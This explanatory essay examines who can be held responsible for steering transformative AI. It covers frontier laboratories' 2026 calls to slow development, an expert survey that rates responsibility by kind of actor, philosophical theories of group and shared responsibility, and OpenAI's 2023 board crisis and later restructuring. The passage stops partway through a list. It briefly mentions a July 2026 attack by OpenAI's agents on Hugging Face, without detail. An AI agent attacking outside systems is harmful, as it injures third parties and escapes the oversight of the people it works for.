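# Who Can Be Held Responsible for Steering Transformative AI

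## What steering and responsibility mean, and whom experts name

Responsibility for steering transformative AI is a problem in AI governance about which people and organisations can change the course of advanced AI development, which of them have the right to, and which can be held accountable for what they do or fail to do. Transformative AI means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Because this definition depends only on the technology's effects, a collection of narrow tools could meet it, as could a single system with human-like abilities. The companies closest to building such AI are the frontier laboratories, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

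In September 2026 the heads of several frontier laboratories said that AI was advancing too fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Of the three steps he proposed, Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a laboratory with access close to an employee's. The other two steps, common limits among companies in democratic countries and agreement between governments, depend on others. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said that development needs to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company would hold back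 on its own where it needed to, but that "broader interventions are required".

Only these companies were training their models, however, and as ABC News pointed out, the leading start-ups could in theory slow down at any time. The usual explanation for why they had not is a collective action problem, in which each actor has reason to do what leaves all of them worse off. A laboratory that slows while its rivals carry on loses customers and influence to them without making the world much safer. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had described the same problem in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and said it applied to countries too. If that is right, the people closest to the technology's development think the pace is dangerous but do not think it is up to them to set it.

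### Steering, capacity and standing

Steering means deliberately changing the pace, direction or safety conditions of AI development. Many people affect AI development without steering it. A chatbot subscriber, for example, contributes a little money towards training the next model but has no say in what that model will be. The same person steers, or tries to, by joining a boycott that demands slower releases. People can also steer indirectly, by influencing others. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, distinguishes the levers that an actor holds over AI from the pathways by which it can influence other actors who hold levers. An engineer who cannot stop a training run may still be able to persuade a director to stop it.

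"Responsible" has two senses that are easily confused. Backward-looking responsibility concerns what has already happened. If a plumber fits a pipe badly and it bursts in a rented flat, others may rightly blame him for the flood or make him pay for it. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring something about or prevent it. The tenant who is at home when the pipe bursts did nothing wrong, but she has a duty to turn off the water. If she does nothing, she will be to blame as well, because neglecting a forward-looking duty creates backward-looking responsibility. Most argument about transformative AI concerns forward-looking duties, because the worst harms that people fear have not happened. But questions of blame have begun to arise, notably over the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which Amodei gives as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

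Capacity is the power, knowledge and resources to affect the outcome. Standing is the right to steer, or to call another actor to account. A man with a chainsaw has the capacity to fell the dead tree in his neighbour's garden, but she has the standing to decide whether it is felled because she owns it, even if she couldn't fell it herself.

In July, Fortune (2026) attributed to experts the claim that no single company can credibly slow down on its own. Whether this is true depends on what the company is trying to slow. It can certainly slow its own work, as Anthropic later did by delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Gangwar, 2026). But this may not slow the frontier, since a rival can catch up and overtake the company. A less flattering reading of the claim is that a laboratory could slow down but thinks it would lose too much. That may be a good reason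 not to slow down, but it differs from inability, because a duty lapses when someone is unable to fulfil it, whereas a heavy loss only weighs against fulfilling it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) replied to Amodei by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was preparing a share sale and was, in his view, winning the race that its chief executive proposed to regulate. OpenAI had conceded part of this in June, arguing in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must have the final word on rules and safeguards.

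This concession gives a laboratory less reason to wait than it seems to. A company needs standing to set limits for everyone else, but it doesn't need the public's permission to train its own next model more slowly. Its directors and shareholders may object, but that is an internal dispute. So Karpf's objection counts against Amodei writing rules for the industry, but hardly at all against Anthropic restraining itself.

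### Four questions for any actor

Any candidate for responsibility, from a chip maker to a parliament, has to face four questions.

1. Is it an agent at all? A person is. An organisation may be, if it is a group agent, which forms its own judgements and acts on them through a decision procedure, as a company with a working board appears to do. "Humanity" has no such procedure, and neither does "the AI industry".
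2. Can it change the outcome? This is the question of capacity, and it needs a stated outcome: one company's next model, the pace of the whole frontier, or the harm that reaches the public.
3. Has it the right to? Ownership, law, a democratic mandate or being in the path of the harm might each confer standing, and people disagree about how much weight each should carry.
4. Can anyone make it answer? Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences. A court is such a forum. A chief executive's followers on social media are not.

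The answers to these questions often differ for the same actor. A driver who scrapes a parked car at night and leaves is clearly an agent and to blame, but if nobody saw the number plate, no one can make him answer for it. A small country's parliament may have every right to protect its citizens from a model trained abroad but very little power to change how the developer trains it. The answers do depend on each other in one way, since an actor that lacks either agency or capacity cannot have a forward-looking duty. But an actor that could acquire the power to help may have a duty to acquire it.

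### Whom 272 experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about responsibility. The experts came from universities, industry, government and civil society. The study used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, read how the others answered and why, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

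The panel considered 24 risks, which range from discrimination and fraud to weapons development and AI systems pursuing unintended goals. Each expert rated responsibility only for risks within his or her own field, so the number of people behind the figures for any one risk varies from 34 to 163. For each risk they scored seven kinds of actor:

- developers of general-purpose AI;
- developers of specialised AI;
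- deployers, who put AI systems into service;
- infrastructure providers, who supply computing power, cloud services or data;
- governance actors, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies;
- users;
- affected stakeholders, such as members of the public and employees subject to decisions made with AI.

The scale ran from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". Saeri and colleagues told the panel that responsibility has three parts. *Obligation* is how far the actor should take the lead in addressing the risk, *capability* is how far it has the skills and resources to do so, and *causal influence* is how far it causes or contributes to the harm. Their introduction instead describes causal influence as allowing the harm to happen by failing to act. For example, a government contributes little to a cyberattack that criminals carry out with a commercial model, but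 it may well have allowed the attack by failing to regulate the model. An expert with the introduction's wording in mind would therefore have reason to score governments higher.

General-purpose developers received median ratings of 4 to 5 across nearly all 24 risks, and the experts reached consensus on this for most risks. Consensus required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. Governance actors also received 4 to 5 across most risks, while affected stakeholders received 2 to 3. In discussing the results, Saeri and colleagues call infrastructure providers' responsibility "comparatively low" in one place and include them among actors with "moderate to high" responsibility in another. A middling score would roughly fit both descriptions. The category also combines firms that supply computing power with firms that supply data, and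 Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two have different responsibilities.

The experts named developers mostly because developers are well placed to reduce risks. Developers choose a model's design and default settings, and because one general-purpose model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons work, a safeguard built into it can reduce several risks at once. By the time a user or deployer could step in, it may be too late. One panel member compared this to social media, where individuals share falsehoods but the platforms are the best place to intervene. Experts who stressed governments argued that the duty to protect the public ultimately falls on governments, and that companies will not follow the public interest until somebody aligns their incentives with it.

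### The gap between the exposed and the responsible

The panel also rated how vulnerable each kind of actor is, again from 1 to 5, and the order nearly reversed. Users and affected stakeholders scored 4 to 5 on almost every risk, while infrastructure providers scored 2 on most. Developers scored 3 to 4, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation, because the direct harms fall on the public instead.

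A gap like this is normal in dangerous industries. Airline passengers die in crashes, and engineers are responsible for preventing them. This is tolerable in aviation because mandatory standards, enforcement and liability make the people who can prevent failures bear some of the consequences. Saeri and colleagues argue that comparable mechanisms in AI are new or missing. That leaves moral hazard, which is economists' term for a situation where those who take a risk do not bear all of its consequences. The weakness of these mechanisms also casts some doubt on the developers' own vulnerability score. If a laboratory is exposed mainly to lawsuits and regulation, its vulnerability depends on how effective the courts and regulators are.

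The study connects this with competitive dynamics, meaning companies or states rushing out AI to gain an advantage. Experts gave these dynamics a mean probability of 16.6% of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations carry on as they are. With pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations, the figure fell to 7%. These numbers are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies, but they fit the worry Saeri and colleagues draw from them, which is that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker rules, so the two kinds of actor with the highest ratings could fail together.

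Spreading responsibility more widely might help if deployers and infrastructure providers add their own safeguards. It might equally produce the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a little to an outcome. The panel's low scores for the public avoid that problem. One expert argued that affected people lack the leverage to reduce the risks, and that assigning them responsibility would misplace accountability. That seems right about blame but less convincing about whether they should have a say, because responsibility and influence tend to go together, and a group excused from responsibility is easy to leave out of decisions. The study did not separately measure standing, the right to take part in steering, so its scores don't show whether the public merely has no duty to steer or also has no right to.

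### What the ratings leave open

The panel was partly self-selected. Some members volunteered through a public form, and of the 826 people the researchers could track from invitation to response, 163 took part. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do. Most of the sample (79%) came from Europe or North America, which matters a lot when the question is what governments owe and to whom. The last round closed months before the Hugging Face attack and the laboratories' calls to slow down, either of which might have changed the scores.

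Saeri and colleagues judge the disagreement over responsibility to be largely normative, so including more experts from more places would not settle all of it. For example, whether a cloud company shares responsibility for what its customers train depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes, which data cannot determine.

The larger difficulty for the puzzle of September 2026 is that each expert gave a single score for all three parts of responsibility. Saeri and colleagues say they did not separate who could act from who should act or whose action would be decisive. A score of 5 for a developer might mean that the expert thinks it has both the duty and the means to act, or that the expert thinks its duty is overwhelming but its means are poor. The study therefore records whom experts hold responsible but does not show that those actors can act.

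Moreover, the experts rated categories of actor, which can't make decisions the way a single organization can. OpenAI has a board that votes, but no such body decides for all "general-purpose AI developers". The governance category is odder still because it combines legislatures, which can pass binding laws, with standards bodies, which mostly write voluntary standards. Experts could rate either category highly even if no member could reduce the risk alone, which is roughly what the laboratories were saying about themselves.

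## When a group can be held responsible

The public blames companies and governments, although neither has a mind in the ordinary sense. Philosophers disagree about whether such groups ever literally deserve this blame. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, calls the two sides individualism, the view that only human beings can bear responsibility, and collectivism, the view that some organised groups can bear it too, in addition to whatever their members bear.

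The standard example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy about safety from top to bottom, but nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. The law required an individual culprit, so the company's general sloppiness did not count.

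List, a collectivist himself, rejects as a non sequitur the argument that the ferry company was responsible because somebody must have been. If an unforeseeable crush in a town centre injures pedestrians and nobody did anything wrong, nobody is to blame, and it would be silly to blame "the crowd". The ferry disaster may have been the same. To hold the ferry company responsible, a collectivist has to show what it had that the crowd lacked.

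### What makes a company an agent

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the American philosopher Peter French argued that a company has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of positions and their powers, and rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's own. A manager's order for steel is the company's order if it follows the chart and company policy, whereas her order of a garden shed for herself is only her own. The managers who vote for a merger may each have private motives, such as hoping for a promotion, but the company's reason is the one that fits its policy.

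An organization chart may not show how people actually make decisions. If a founder decides everything privately and the board approves it the next morning, French's account treats the founder's decisions as the company's. French also claimed more than he needed to when he said that corporations belong to the moral community on an equal footing with human beings. List thinks that companies can have rights only where this serves people, as the right to own property does, because companies are not conscious. If List is right, people can blame a laboratory without owing it anything for its own sake.

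Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) and List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) began from a more general question, which is what anything at all must be like before it is fit to bear responsibility. List gives three conditions:

- *Moral agency.* It acts on goals and beliefs, can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and can be guided by those judgements.
- *Relevant information.* It has, or can reasonably get, what it needs to make such judgements.
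- *Free choice.* It has the freedom and control that the choice requires.

On List's definition, even a thermostat acts on goals and beliefs, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating to reach it. Judging right and wrong is much harder, and most animals that clearly have goals cannot do it. Whether a company can make such judgments depends on how people have organized it. Someone's job must be to ask whether a product is wrong to sell, and a judgment that it is wrong must be able to stop the sale.

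A company's "beliefs" and "goals" may be real rather than just a manner of speaking. List argues that economists cannot explain what firms do without treating them as agents that pursue profit based on beliefs about the market, and that scholars of international relations treat states in a similar way. If the best explanations require group agents, we have grounds to presume that group agents exist. As List says, this is only a presumption, and a critic may answer that the explanations are shorthand for very long stories about individuals.

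These conditions might let a company escape blame by being badly organised. A laboratory whose safety team cannot get its findings to the board seems to lack information, and one whose board does not dare refuse its largest investor seems to lack control. List would close this loophole by law, requiring an organisation working where the stakes are high to show, before it receives its charter or licence, that it has the procedures that make it fit to bear responsibility. A ferry company that failed this test could not run ferries. A company training frontier models seems as strong a candidate for such a rule as any.

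### Three directors and a release

The best-known argument for group judgement comes from a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a laboratory's three directors agree to release a model if and only if its safeguards work and its safety tests are reliable, but disagree about whether those conditions are met.

| | Do the safeguards work? | Are the tests reliable? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
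| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's views are consistent, the board would contradict itself if it adopted the majority view in every column. It would hold that both conditions for release were met and that it should not release the model.

The board can avoid this inconsistency in two ways. It can vote only on release, in which case it withholds the model without an agreed reason. Or it can use the premise-based procedure, voting on the two conditions and letting the conclusion follow, in which case it releases the model although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same pattern in courts in 1986. In the version List uses, a defendant is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and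 the contract was valid. Each of three judges doubts a different one of these points, so all three think he is not liable. Under the premise-based procedure, the court still finds him liable because a majority accepts each point.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty is general. Roughly, suppose a procedure accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members, weights all members equally, and settles each question by the same rule, based only on the votes on that question. No such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements when the questions are logically connected in this way. So a group that wants to stay consistent must be prepared to hold some views that most of its members reject. This undermines a claim by the philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, that ascribing a mental state to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing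 it to the members, because "The board judged that the model was fit for release" can be true when most of the directors judged that it was not.

People sometimes conclude too much from the puzzle. A spreadsheet could apply the premise-based procedure to the directors' votes and get the same surprising result without being a moral agent. The puzzle also doesn't clear Directors B and C of responsibility, because they accepted the procedure, could see what it was about to produce, and could have asked the board to think again. People can become responsible for an outcome by agreeing to the procedure that produces it, as well as by voting for it.

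The puzzle doesn't settle which procedure the board should use either, but it gives a cautious board a reason to prefer a direct vote on release. Anyone who favours release must accept both conditions, so if a majority would vote for release directly, a majority will also accept each condition. The table shows that a majority can accept each condition even when most members oppose release. So when release requires several conditions to hold, voting on each one separately can only make release more likely. A careful board might require a majority in both kinds of vote.

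Pettit argued in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) that the dilemma returns over time even if a board votes on resolutions one at a time. A board might resolve in March that the safeguards work and in May that the tests are reliable. When it considers release in June, it must either act on those resolutions or explain to staff and regulators why it is abandoning them. An organisation that cares about its record will sometimes follow it against its board members' wishes, and this is a large part of what List and Pettit mean by a group with its own point of view.

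### The objection that only persons can be blamed

An individualist can grant all of this and still say that everything a company does is done by its people, so any blame should be divided among them, with none left over for the company itself. List replies that a person's actions depend on her muscles and visual cortex, but neither of those performed them. The analogy is imperfect because employees, unlike muscles, are agents. List anticipates this objection and says that even if some agent did the work of her cerebellum, her actions would still be hers. That seems right, but that agent might also be at fault.

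List accepts the equivalent point about companies. Managers can be responsible for carrying out a decision, directors and owners for authorising it, and founders and policy makers for designing the organisation that produced it, provided they acted knowingly and willingly. The two sides disagree about whether any responsibility is left over after all of these people have been assigned their share.

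Individuals are often responsible for more of what a group does than first appears. Suppose nine directors vote seven to two for a reckless release. No single director changed the result, so if people are responsible only for the difference they make, all seven who voted for it are innocent. A better test is whether a director's vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough to carry the motion. Any five votes were enough, and each of the seven directors' votes was a necessary part of some set of five, so each of them contributed. The individualist can use this test to find plenty of individual blame in cases where no one seems responsible. But she will struggle with the three judges, none of whom voted for liability, and with organisations like the ferry company, if each person's lapse really was small.

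Another version of the objection is that blaming someone partly means expecting them to feel guilty, and a company cannot feel anything. The usual reply is that an organisation can still do what guilt is supposed to lead a person to do. Storrs-Fox points out in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* that a representative can apologise on its behalf, and others can demand compensation or fines. (He adds that a company staffed partly by AI agents would be culpable only for actions in which humans played an appropriate role.) This reply works well if the purpose of blame is to repair harm and change conduct, but badly if the purpose is to make a wrongdoer suffer, because the people who suffer from a company's fine are its shareholders and perhaps its staff, some of whom did nothing wrong.

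A more practical complaint is that talk of corporate conscience distracts from the work of controlling corporations. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that treating companies as moral agents is a mistake, that this mistake is why the corporate social responsibility movement has achieved so little, and that the movement's aims would be better pursued as political goals. The complaint has force, because companies do sometimes publish principles and then ignore them. However, it counts only against relying on a company's conscience, which collectivists need not do. List's licensing proposal, for example, is a political remedy.

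### Groups that are not agents

French and List would not count "the AI industry" as an agent, and neither would an individualist. The industry might still be held responsible, because people sometimes blame a collection of strangers for failing to act together.

Virginia Held defended such blame in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). In one of her cases, passengers on an underground train watch one man attack and kill another, though together they could easily have stopped him. She holds them responsible for not stopping him, because that was obviously the right thing to do. In another, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They could free him if they worked together, but they disagree about how, and he dies. Held blames them for failing to form a group that could decide, because any organised attempt was obviously better than none. She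 does not blame them for failing to carry out any particular rescue, because no particular one was obviously right.

Blame also divides differently in random collections and organised groups. In a passage that List quotes, Held says that if a random collection is responsible, so is each person in it, but an organised group's responsibility does not automatically pass to each member, because the group consists of its members plus a method of deciding. The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid thinks she puts too much weight on organisation. He argues that strangers can fairly be blamed when they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together, even if they have not formed a group.

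The heads of the frontier laboratories look more like the passers-by at the collapsed building than like the train passengers. There are few of them, they can call each other, and several have said publicly that development should slow, but they have no agreed method. On Held's account, it would be unfair to blame them for not adopting, say, a six-month halt, but fair to blame them for not setting up a body that could choose between a halt and the alternatives. Each could answer that charge only by showing a serious attempt to set one up. The comparison breaks down over motive, however, because a laboratory could gain customers if coordination fails, and Held's passers-by have no such incentive to let the rescue fail.

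Stephanie Collins's *Group Duties* (2019) offers a stricter scheme, which sorts groups into collectives, coalitions and combinations. A collective has a decision procedure distinct from those of its members. Companies are collectives, and so are states, as Collins had argued earlier in *Distributing States' Duties*. The members of a coalition share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it, but they have no common decision procedure. Any other set of agents, such as everyone in Paris today, is a combination. Only collectives can have duties as groups. In coalitions and combinations, the duties belong to individual members, who may be required to respond to one another so that together they bring about the result, or to take steps towards forming a collective that could do so.

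On this scheme the AI industry is a combination. If the laboratories that say they want to slow down are sincere and would work together given the chance, they form a coalition within the industry. "The industry must slow down" is therefore either false or a loose way of saying something about each company, such as that it must offer terms to the others and answer the terms it receives. Held would consider the companies responsible together for failing to organise, while Collins would consider each responsible for its own failure to try. The difference matters little in practice, because both accounts would have a chief executive do much the same thing.

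Organisations can also make it hard to tell which individuals are responsible, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known or controlled very little. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because then no individual in it has to worry about being blamed. He proposed asking whether each official's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses that official. He did not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same in the official's place, which is also familiar from AI laboratories.

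Thompson's worry about blaming organisations is fair, but it applies only if there is a fixed amount of responsibility, so that assigning more to the company leaves less for its staff. List's theory does not imply this. A court can fine a laboratory and still find that the manager who hid a test result was at fault.

### Two ways of assigning duties

When several agents could prevent a harm or put it right, somebody has to decide which of them should. The political theorists David Miller and Iris Marion Young gave influential and rather different answers to that question.

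Miller (2001), in *Distributing Responsibilities*, asks who has a special obligation to put a bad situation right, meaning one that other agents don't share equally. Suppose a boy who can't swim pushes a girl into a lake. A stranger on the bank can swim, and the girl's father is a little further off. The boy is connected to her situation by causation and blame, the stranger by capacity, and the father by community, the tie between people who belong together. Miller thinks that any of these connections can be the basis for a duty, but that none is always decisive. When they conflict, people have to weigh them case by case, without a formula. In a 2007 book he extended the list to six by adding benefit from the harm and what he calls outcome responsibility, which is responsibility for the results of one's actions whether or not one is to blame for them. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and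 Climate Change*, applied the problem of distributing responsibility to climate change.

The theory is based on Miller's conviction, quoted by Brooks, that it is "morally intolerable" to let remediable suffering continue, so people must hold some person or collective agent responsible for relieving it. Miller is discussing a duty to help, which people can to some extent assign, as a ship's crew assigns the night watch. His argument therefore differs from the similar-sounding inference that List rejected in the ferry case, that someone must be to blame because it would be bad if no one were. People have to discover whether anyone is to blame.

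Brooks raises a different objection in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, which is that under Miller's theory a state may escape the duty to remedy deprivation elsewhere even if it caused the deprivation and is to blame for it. The boy at the lake might likewise walk home while the stranger goes into the water. We could naturally add that he owes her something afterwards. Brooks also notes that no international mechanism makes states deliver the help they owe, and a theory of who has the duty cannot create one.

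Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) starts from the example of sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt is separated from the woman who sewed it by a long chain of firms, and has not wronged her in any way a court would recognise. In a version of the essay prepared for a congress, Young (2005) reports that J.C. Penney alone contracted with over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. Small subcontractors often worked at the edge of solvency, while the big brands usually made handsome profits. Young calls the result structural injustice. It exists when many people, each pursuing their own ends within accepted rules, together put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while others gain power or plenty from the same arrangements.

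For such cases Young proposed a social connection model, on which everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. She contrasted this with a liability model, which looks for a culprit. Her model does not single out perpetrators, it calls into question conditions that people normally accept, and it looks forward more than back. People share the responsibility and can discharge it only by acting together. To help them decide what to do, she suggested that they consider four things:

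- *power*, or how much influence they have over the process;
- *privilege*, or how much they gain from it;
- *interest*, or how much they stand to gain from changing it, which brings in the victims themselves;
- *collective ability*, or whether they already belong to an organisation, such as a union or a church, that could act.

### The AI industry

Miller's theory assigns responsibility to particular parties rather than to the industry as a whole. If criminals commit fraud with a company's voice-cloning model, the company helped to cause the fraud, may be to blame for weak safeguards, and can change the model. The victims' government has a tie to them and the power to legislate. The chip maker that supplied the company has only a remote causal connection to the fraud. Responsibility therefore falls first on the company and the government, and the chip maker may have none.

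The theory's conclusions are less certain for a catastrophe that has not happened. Nobody has yet caused the harm or become blameworthy for it, so responsibility has to be assigned mainly on the basis of capacity and community, along with any blame for creating a risk. That shifts the duty towards governments and towards any firm that could slow frontier AI development, even one that has behaved well.

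On Young's model, laboratories, chip makers, investors, engineers and paying subscribers all share responsibility because they contribute to the process, though they share it in different ways. Laboratories and chip makers have power. Investors and well-paid engineers have privilege, even when they have little power. Employees also have some collective ability, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* demonstrated. People whose jobs or safety are at stake have an interest, and on her view this means they share the responsibility too. Miller, by contrast, treats victims mainly as people to whom others owe a remedy.

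The theories also disagree about when a laboratory has done enough. Miller thinks a company that repairs its own model may have fulfilled its duty. Young thinks the company must also join others in changing the competitive conditions that made everyone hurry, because the repair leaves those conditions in place. Young's view is close to what the laboratories say about themselves.

That closeness is a reason for suspicion. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down the guilt of political collectives, citing the American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. Martha Nussbaum made a related point in her foreword to Young's posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011): people who had a duty to act and did nothing must at some stage be to blame. Otherwise, a laboratory could say every year that the race is a shared problem and never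 have to answer for failing to act the year before.

Young's reasons for not singling out perpetrators also fit the clothing industry better than frontier AI. A shirt passes through dozens of firms, and shoppers can't trace the effects of their own purchases. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each knows what it trained and when. These companies face competitive pressure, but their position is more like a big clothing brand's than a struggling subcontractor's. Miller's approach therefore seems better for working out what a particular laboratory owes, and Young's for explaining why one laboratory's good conduct might not be enough.

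Neither theory easily covers an accident that kills everyone, including the developers. Young's definition of structural injustice requires some people to gain power or plenty while others are threatened. Mass unemployment alongside vast profits would fit that definition, but such an accident might not. Miller's theory distributes the task of putting a situation right, and the accident would leave nobody to do it.

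### Humanity

On nearly all of these theories, humanity cannot decide what to do about AI, though people often say it must. For Collins, humanity is a combination and has no duties as a group. Held could ask whether eight billion strangers are at fault for failing to organise, but the passers-by in her example could see each other and the trapped man, while most of humanity has no way to begin organising.

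Miller's theory excludes humanity as the responsible group almost by definition, because a special obligation falls on some agents and not others. Young reaches a similar conclusion by rejecting the view that merely being human gives everyone the same obligations to everyone else. She instead bases duties of justice on the connections between people whose actions affect each other's lives.

It is unclear how much connection is enough to make someone responsible. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) sets out to clarify what "connection" means in Young's theory, and AI makes the question harder. If a shopper is connected to a sweatshop, a chatbot subscriber is connected to the AI industry. Someone whose old blog posts ended up in the training data has also contributed, without choosing to or knowing it. A farmer who has never been online has probably contributed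 nothing, but a global catastrophe would kill her too.

Miller and Young would probably agree that the farmer has no duty to steer AI, which leaves open whether she has a right to a say. They would disagree about the subscriber. Young would give her a modest duty to join others in pressing for change. Miller would look first to agents with stronger connections, and he has little reason to look further as long as a laboratory or a government can deal with the danger.

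## OpenAI's board: who inside a laboratory can stop it

OpenAI's founders gave a small board of directors the job of acting on humanity's behalf. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Training large models soon required more money than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that outsiders could invest in. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and a total of more than $13 billion by 2024, in return for a capped share of future profits.

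The nonprofit's directors also governed the subsidiary, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. Their duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people, benefits everyone, and they could give up profit to pursue it. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. An ordinary company's directors would struggle to justify that commitment to their shareholders. The OpenAI board's strongest power was that it could dismiss the chief executive.

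### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

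Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board refused, and on Sunday night it hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter telling the directors to reinstate both men and resign. The signatories said they might otherwise follow Altman to Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

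The two sides settled late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was soon joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he agreed to an investigation. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that trust between him and the old board had broken down but that his conduct had not required his removal, and he then rejoined the board.

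WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because directors can't oversee safety without information they trust, even if no particular model worries them. Still, the crisis tested whether the board could replace a chief executive, which is probably harder than delaying a model, since few employees would resign over a late release.

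### Why the power to dismiss was not control

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they had little control over OpenAI's staff or computing power. The staff could leave, and Microsoft could hire them to continue their work because it supplied the computing power and had rights to use OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held out, they might have been left with a nonprofit without staff, while the same people built much the same models for Microsoft, which had no special duty to humanity.

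According to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". In principle they could have been right, since closing a laboratory that is about to do something terrible may be the best thing its board can do. But closing it only helps if the work stops too, and Microsoft's offer meant that the work would probably have continued. The Mint article infers from Microsoft's lack of a board seat that it had no power to help steer OpenAI, but the events of November 2023 suggest that Microsoft did not need a seat to have that power.

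The directors might have won if they had refused to settle, since it is much easier for employees to threaten to resign than to do it. The staff also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of some of their shares, so the 90% figure does not reliably measure what they thought of Altman's candour. The directors weakened their own position by giving the staff no reasons to weigh against loyalty to Altman, and by telling Microsoft of the dismissal only minutes before they told everyone else. A board with a documented case and a successor whom the staff respected might have made the dismissal stand.

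The directors needed enough people willing to carry out their decision. On Peter French's account of companies, the dismissal was OpenAI's own act, because the board had the authority to make it and followed the rules. But almost all OpenAI employees declined to go along with it.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Investors next tried to change the structure. According to Mint, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would become debt unless the company turned into a more conventional business. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit side, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But OpenAI is a Delaware charity with its headquarters and assets in California, so it had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states. In October 2025 they conditionally allowed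 a revised plan.

The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning its directors must balance shareholders' interests with the public good. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the Group, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), and employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. Later funding rounds have probably diluted these stakes.

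The Foundation's authority does not depend on its 26%. It holds a special class of shares that gives it alone the right to appoint the Group's directors, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, by a coalition critical of the restructuring, describes that right as "non-exclusive". The memorandum's other main conditions are these:

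- On safety and security matters, the Group's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
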